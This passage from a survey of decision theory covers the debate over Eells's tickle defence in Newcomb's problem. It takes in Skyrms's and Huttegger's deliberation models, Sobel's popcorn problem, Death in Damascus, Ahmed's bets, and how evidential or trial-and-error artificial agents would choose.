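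Eells and Sober had anticipated this, suggesting that applying standards of rational choice becomes less appropriate as slips become less random, so that the evidential rule goes wrong only to the extent that the agent shouldn't be using it. Armendt doubts that appropriateness comes in degrees. Even if it does, he argues, the rule fails in problems where using it is largely appropriate. The example of the 1,000 people supports him. Deliberation settles what 999 of them do, so a theory of rational choice surely applies to their problem, yet the one exception reverses the rule's advice.

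An evidentialist could respond by applying the rule to choices instead of acts. A person who may slip controls only the choice, and in the first two rows of the table the choice gives no evidence about the box. Choosing both boxes is then worth about $999 more, even with the slip. This seems the best way to protect Eells's argument from slips, but the argument then depends entirely on his premise that only beliefs and desires influence a rational person's choice.

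Armendt has a counterexample to that premise too. In it, an otherwise perfectly rational person believes that space aliens influence their choices in a random 1 per cent of problems, in ways that don't depend wholly on the person's beliefs and desires. Armendt thinks it absurd to say that decision theory doesn't apply to the other 99 per cent, and the person can't tell in advance which problems those are.

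Leeds does not apply the case to Newcomb's problem, but we can. Suppose your beliefs and desires lead you to choose both boxes whenever the aliens leave you alone. When the aliens interfere, they make you choose one box half the time, and the predictor foresees their influence as accurately as it foresees your own reasoning. You would then choose one box only because of the aliens, and in those cases the predictor will have put the million in the box nine times in ten. Knowing your own beliefs and desires would not reduce the correlation between your choice and the prediction. Choosing one box would be worth $900,000 and choosing both $101,000, as in the original calculation, even though the aliens leave you alone 99 times in 100.

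## The debate after 1984, and artificial agents

Leeds's article appears to have drawn no direct reply. Horwich wrote about Newcomb cases in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* (1985), as did Sobel in 1986 and Eells in *The Popcorn Problem* (1989), but none of them listed the article in their references. It is also missing from the bibliography of Arif Ahmed's edited volume *Newcomb's Problem* (2018). The debate turned to the process of deliberation. Eells and Jeffrey had both described an agent who has finished deliberating and knows the result. Skyrms asked whether an agent who follows the evidential rule would ever reach that point.

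### Deliberation as a process

Skyrms published a model of deliberation in 1982 and developed it in 1984. Huttegger explains the feedback loop it starts from. While you are undecided, you have some probability of choosing each act. If you lean towards one box, you will think the million more likely to be there, which can change the values of the acts and so change your leaning again. Skyrms assumed that your probability of two-boxing, x, rises while two-boxing has the higher evidential value, falls while one-boxing does, and stops changing when the values are equal.

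If your probabilities for the million stay at 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing, you will drift to one-boxing from almost any starting point. But keeping them fixed leaves out what Eells thought you would learn about yourself. Skyrms therefore let the gap between the two probabilities depend on x. The gap is wide while you are undecided and shrinks smoothly to zero as you become certain of either act.

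Suppose, as a made-up example, that the gap is 3.2 × x × (1 − x), where x is your probability of two-boxing. The gap is then 0.8 when x is one half. One-boxing is ahead whenever the gap exceeds 0.001, which happens when x is between about 0.0003 and 0.9997. Within that range, you become steadily more confident that you will take one box, until x reaches 0.0003, where the two acts have equal value and deliberation stops. If x fell any lower, two-boxing would be ahead and x would rise again. You are left 99.97 per cent sure of one-boxing but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". You end up two-boxing only if you were more than 99.97 per cent sure of it at the start.

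Because the acts have equal value at the stopping point, the evidential rule arguably permits both. The causal rule forbids one-boxing, so the two rules still conflict.

Eells replied in 1984 with a different model. As Sobel describes it, the agent works out the values, leans towards a decision, recalculates the values in light of that leaning, and continues until nothing changes. Eells dropped Skyrms's assumption about how x moves and added the urgency of deciding, which makes the agent avoid indecision in the later stages. He argued that such an agent ends up taking both boxes. Huttegger objects that how much someone hurries or procrastinates is not part of their preferences about outcomes, so Eells had in effect proposed a new decision theory. Huttegger also doubts that urgency alone favours two boxes over one. The made-up formula supports this doubt, since an agent who wants to be certain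 of something and is already 99.97 per cent sure of one-boxing needs only a slight increase in confidence to be certain of one-boxing.

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule for x but thinks a rational agent has no reason to stop at x = 0.0003. The acts are equal in value there, but the choice is still evidence about the box, so further thought may reveal something. In his 2023 model, the probabilities of the million given each act move towards each other throughout deliberation, whatever x is, and stay equal once they meet. Suppose each round of reflection halves the gap, starting from 0.8. One-boxing has the higher value for the first nine rounds, and x falls. After the tenth round the gap is 0.0008, two-boxing has the higher value, and x rises until you are certain that you will take both boxes.

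The model assumes that reflection removes the correlation, which is the point Eells's critics dispute. Huttegger accepts that this will not always happen, because deliberation can go round in circles without producing information and some influences on a choice may be hidden from the chooser. He defends the assumption for agents who act with "integrity", meaning that only their probabilities, their utilities and a decision rule they accept determine their choice. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had made a stronger claim, that your present choice is never evidence *for you* about the past. If Ramsey was right, the correlation in Newcomb's problem disappears for anyone making the choice.

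Huttegger holds that evidential and causal decision theory conflict only when agents expect not to be fully effective, because something besides their reasons influences their choices. He adds that causal reasoners under hidden influences are in an awkward position too, since they may choose correctly for the wrong reasons. But they still get the advice to take both boxes, which evidential reasoners may not.

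### The popcorn problem

Sobel argued in 1986 that the evidential rule can go wrong even if deliberation removes the correlation completely. In his example, you are in a cinema and want popcorn, but are nearly sure the vendor has sold out. You also believe that the cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too fast for you to notice, when and only when there is some left. You think you are so suggestible that you will almost certainly go for popcorn if the signal influences you and stay in your seat if it doesn't. Sobel gives only rough values, such as "very good" and "bad", but the following numbers fit them.

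| | There is popcorn | There is none |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | −10 |
| Stay | −2 | 0 |

Neither act is better in both columns. Suppose that your probability of there being popcorn is 0.05, but 0.95 given that you go. The causal values are:

U(go) = 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−10) = −9

U(stay) = 0.05 × (−2) + 0.95 × 0 = −0.1

The evidential value of going is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9, while staying is worth at most 0, so you should go by the evidential rule. By the causal rule, you should stay. Sobel thinks staying is plainly right, since you are nearly sure there is nothing to buy.

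When the evidential agent deliberates, going looks better than staying, so the agent becomes more confident that it will go. Going is a sign of popcorn, so the agent's probability for popcorn rises from 0.05 towards 0.95. Suppose that by the end of deliberation the act gives no further evidence, and the probability is 0.95 whether the agent goes or stays. Going is then worth 9 and staying −1.9. Both rules now favour going, although the agent has learned nothing about the vendor's stock.

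Screening off makes the probability of popcorn the same for both acts, but it does not determine what that probability is. With these numbers, going is better whenever the shared probability is above 5/11, or about 45 per cent. In Newcomb's problem the shared probability does not affect which act is better, because two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever that probability is. Sobel suspected that Eells might have given up on tickles long before if he had not concentrated on problems like Newcomb's.

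Jeffrey's ratifiability test also recommends going. If you have decided to go, there is probably popcorn even if an accident keeps you in your seat, so going is better. If you have decided to stay but find yourself going, the signal has probably influenced you, so going is still a sign of popcorn and again looks better. Sobel finds this example more natural than van Fraassen's story of two prisoners who slip together.

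Eells denied in 1989 that the case was a genuine counterexample. An evidentialist can point out that the agent's growing inclination to go comes from a calculation. An agent who knows this has no reason to attribute the inclination to the signal. Going would then be no evidence about whether there is popcorn, the probability of popcorn would stay near 0.05, and the evidential rule would recommend staying seated.

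Sobel mentions another version that avoids this reply. In it, the manager is a reliable predictor who stocks popcorn only for customers who will come for it, and he could presumably foresee your calculation too. But going is then less obviously a mistake. Customers who follow the evidential rule will usually find popcorn, and a one-boxer will say that this is a good reason to follow it. Sobel's argument that screening off is not enough holds in either version, but staying looks clearly right to both sides only in the version with the signal.

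Huttegger's model has the same limitation. Khan's *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) applies the model to a traveller who meets Death in Damascus and learns that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death, a reliable predictor, has already written down where he will look for her. Surviving adds 10 to her utility, and fleeing subtracts 1.

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
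|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

Under the simple evidential rule, she should stay, because Death will probably find her in either city and fleeing costs extra. A causal reasoner who leans towards staying will expect Death in Damascus and want to flee, and one who leans towards fleeing will want to stay. If deliberation removes the correlation between her choice and Death's location, she should flee if the probability that he is in Aleppo is below 45 per cent and stay if it is above. The result therefore depends on how deliberation removes the correlation. Khan proves that these details make no difference in Newcomb's problem but can change the outcome in Damascus, and concludes that the tickle approach needs further work before it can fully reconcile the two theories.

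### Ratifiability and causal judgements

Skyrms's definition of ratifiability already requires causal judgement. In 1990 he argued that applying even Jeffrey's original theory requires it, because the agent must identify which propositions they can make true.

A result in the same article shows how the argument for two-boxing can depend on causal reasoning. Skyrms proves that if you know you will end up choosing an act with the highest expected utility, given whatever you have learned by then, you can be sure of choosing a ratifiable act. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is infallible, two-boxing is the only ratifiable act, so you must be certain from the start that you will take both boxes and that the opaque one is empty. The proof uses causal expected utility, with probabilities for states that the agent cannot influence. Someone who expects to maximise evidential value instead cannot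 use it, so although its conclusion looks like the one Jeffrey wanted, it gives a committed evidentialist no reason to take both boxes.

Skyrms also tested the hope that the two rules will agree by the time the agent acts. He used the nice demon, which pays 1 for the first act and 2 for the second if it predicted your choice. Suppose you are certain that the demon is right, and 90 per cent sure that you will choose the first act. Your probability for a mistaken prediction is then zero, and you cannot coherently raise it later. If you did, a bettor could get from you, for nothing, a bet that pays $1 if the demon is wrong, and later sell it back to you at a positive price, so you would lose money whatever happened.

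The evidential values therefore stay at 1 and 2 throughout deliberation. If you settle on the first act, its causal value is 1 and the second's is 0, so the two rules rank the acts in opposite orders. Skyrms concluded that no coherent model in which these probabilities change smoothly can make the rules agree from every starting point.

The same reasoning limits Huttegger's model. If you are certain that Newcomb's predictor is infallible, closing the gap would require giving some probability to an error you had ruled out. Huttegger notes that in many models of deliberation, an agent who starts with such extreme probabilities never revises them. His argument therefore works best for a predictor who is reliable but fallible.

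Some philosophers thought the causal rule, too, had to be supplemented with ratifiability. Armendt discusses a case from Eells and William Harper in which a predictor forecasts only whether you will choose option C.

| | Predictor forecast C | Predictor did not forecast C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

Only B is ratifiable. If you decide on A, the predictor has probably not forecast C, and B would be better; if you decide on C, A would be better. But the causal rule recommends A if you start out more than 50 per cent sure that the predictor forecast C. Eells and Harper counted this against the causal rule. Armendt thinks you should simply choose A. You should use anything you learn from watching yourself deliberate, but the causal rule already allows for that.

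Jeffrey later argued instead that Newcomb problems are not decisions. In his view, people who face them have so much evidence linking their acts to the state of the world that they cannot regard their choices as free causes of what happens. This protects the evidential rule from the counterexample, but it gives up the attempt to show that the rule recommends taking both boxes.

### Accepting one-boxing

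If these attempts at reconciliation fail, an evidentialist can still accept one-boxing. Horwich defended the evidential approach on general grounds in 1985. He argued that everyday intuitions cannot settle the dispute, because the two rules agree in normal circumstances. He also objected that the causal rule is more complex, treats the past and the future differently for no good reason, and allows for situations in which every act is irrational. He added that it separates what you should do from what you should hope for, as in Newcomb's problem, where a causal reasoner should take both boxes while wishing to be the kind of person who takes one.

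Arif Ahmed defended the evidential rule in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). He accepts the tickle defence for smoking, as *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* explains, but recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. *Newcomb University* quotes a line from his later work in which he compares the certainty that one-boxing will enrich us to the certainty that water will wet us.

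One argument in Ahmed's book doesn't need a predictor. Suppose you believe the past and the laws of nature together determine everything you do. Someone offers you a choice of two bets on the proposition that the past was such as to cause you to take the second bet.

| | The proposition is true | The proposition is false |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first bet | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Take the second bet | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

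The causal rule recommends the first bet, because it is better in both columns and you cannot affect the past. But if you take the first bet, the proposition is certain to be false and you lose $1, while if you take the second, it is certain to be true and you win $1. The evidential rule therefore recommends the second bet.

Eells's defence cannot make the two rules agree here. However much you know about your beliefs and desires, taking the second bet guarantees that the proposition is true and taking the first guarantees that it is false. Self-knowledge therefore cannot screen off the act from the past. The example is a serious problem for the causal rule as it stands, but it doesn't force anyone to one-box. The laws of nature rule out taking the first bet if the proposition is true, but they allow taking both boxes when the million is there. A two-boxer could therefore change the causal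 rule for bets like Ahmed's and still take both boxes.

### Artificial agents

An evidential agent needs to know how well agents who choose each act tend to do. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that this is easier to learn than what the causal rule requires, because observation alone is enough. A designer can record what similar agents observed, what they chose and how well they did, then estimate the average result of each act given what those agents observed.

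What such an agent does will then depend on what the records contain. In the imaginary group of 1,000 choosers used to explain Eells's argument, one-boxers average $868,000 and two-boxers $133,000, so an evidential program will take one box if the records contain only choices and winnings. If the records also include each chooser's beliefs and desires, and the program knows its own, two-boxing has the advantage by $1,000.

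The program would need a lot of data to detect so small an advantage. Among the choosers whose beliefs and desires usually lead to one-boxing, only 20 took both boxes, and 18 of them got the million. If one more had got it, their share would have risen from 90 to 95 per cent, and the value of two-boxing by $50,000. To estimate the difference between one-boxers' and two-boxers' shares with a standard error of 0.001, the program would need about 180,000 records of each act from choosers of this kind.

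The online essay *Smoking Lesion Steelman* tentatively suggests a general version of Eells's idea. The evidential and causal rules would agree for ideal agents who could take account of every input to their own decision process. Imperfect agents often cannot do this, and the evidential rule then misleads them. On this view, the causal rule corrects the error by ignoring any correlation that full self-knowledge would have screened off.

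Suppose the predictor runs an exact copy of an artificial agent's program on the same inputs. The agent may know all its inputs and still not know its answer until it has finished calculating. Until then, one-boxing would be conclusive evidence that the copy also chose one box, and two-boxing that it chose both. A list of the agent's beliefs and desires would not remove this correlation. Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory*, treats the decision-maker as a computation whose result may be correlated with the results of other computations. He proposes a rule that takes one box in Newcomb's problem but agrees with causal decision theory in Solomon's problem.

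A program can also learn to choose by trial and error, without applying either rule. Suppose it plays many rounds, usually takes the act that has paid more on average, and occasionally tries the other at random. The predictor is right nine times in ten about the program's usual choice but cannot foresee the random trials. If the program usually takes one box, it averages $900,000, but its trials of two-boxing average $901,000, so it eventually switches. If it usually takes both boxes, it averages $101,000 and its trials of one-boxing average $100,000, so it keeps taking both. The random trials work like Jeffrey's slips, and the program can settle only on two-boxing, the ratifiable choice. If the predictor could also foresee the trials, one-boxing would average $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, and the program could settle on one-boxing.

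The program's behaviour here depends on its payoffs and on what the predictor can foresee. By contrast, asking a language model which choice is rational tests which arguments it endorses. A model might defend one-boxing in conversation and still learn to take both boxes if someone trained it on the payoffs above.
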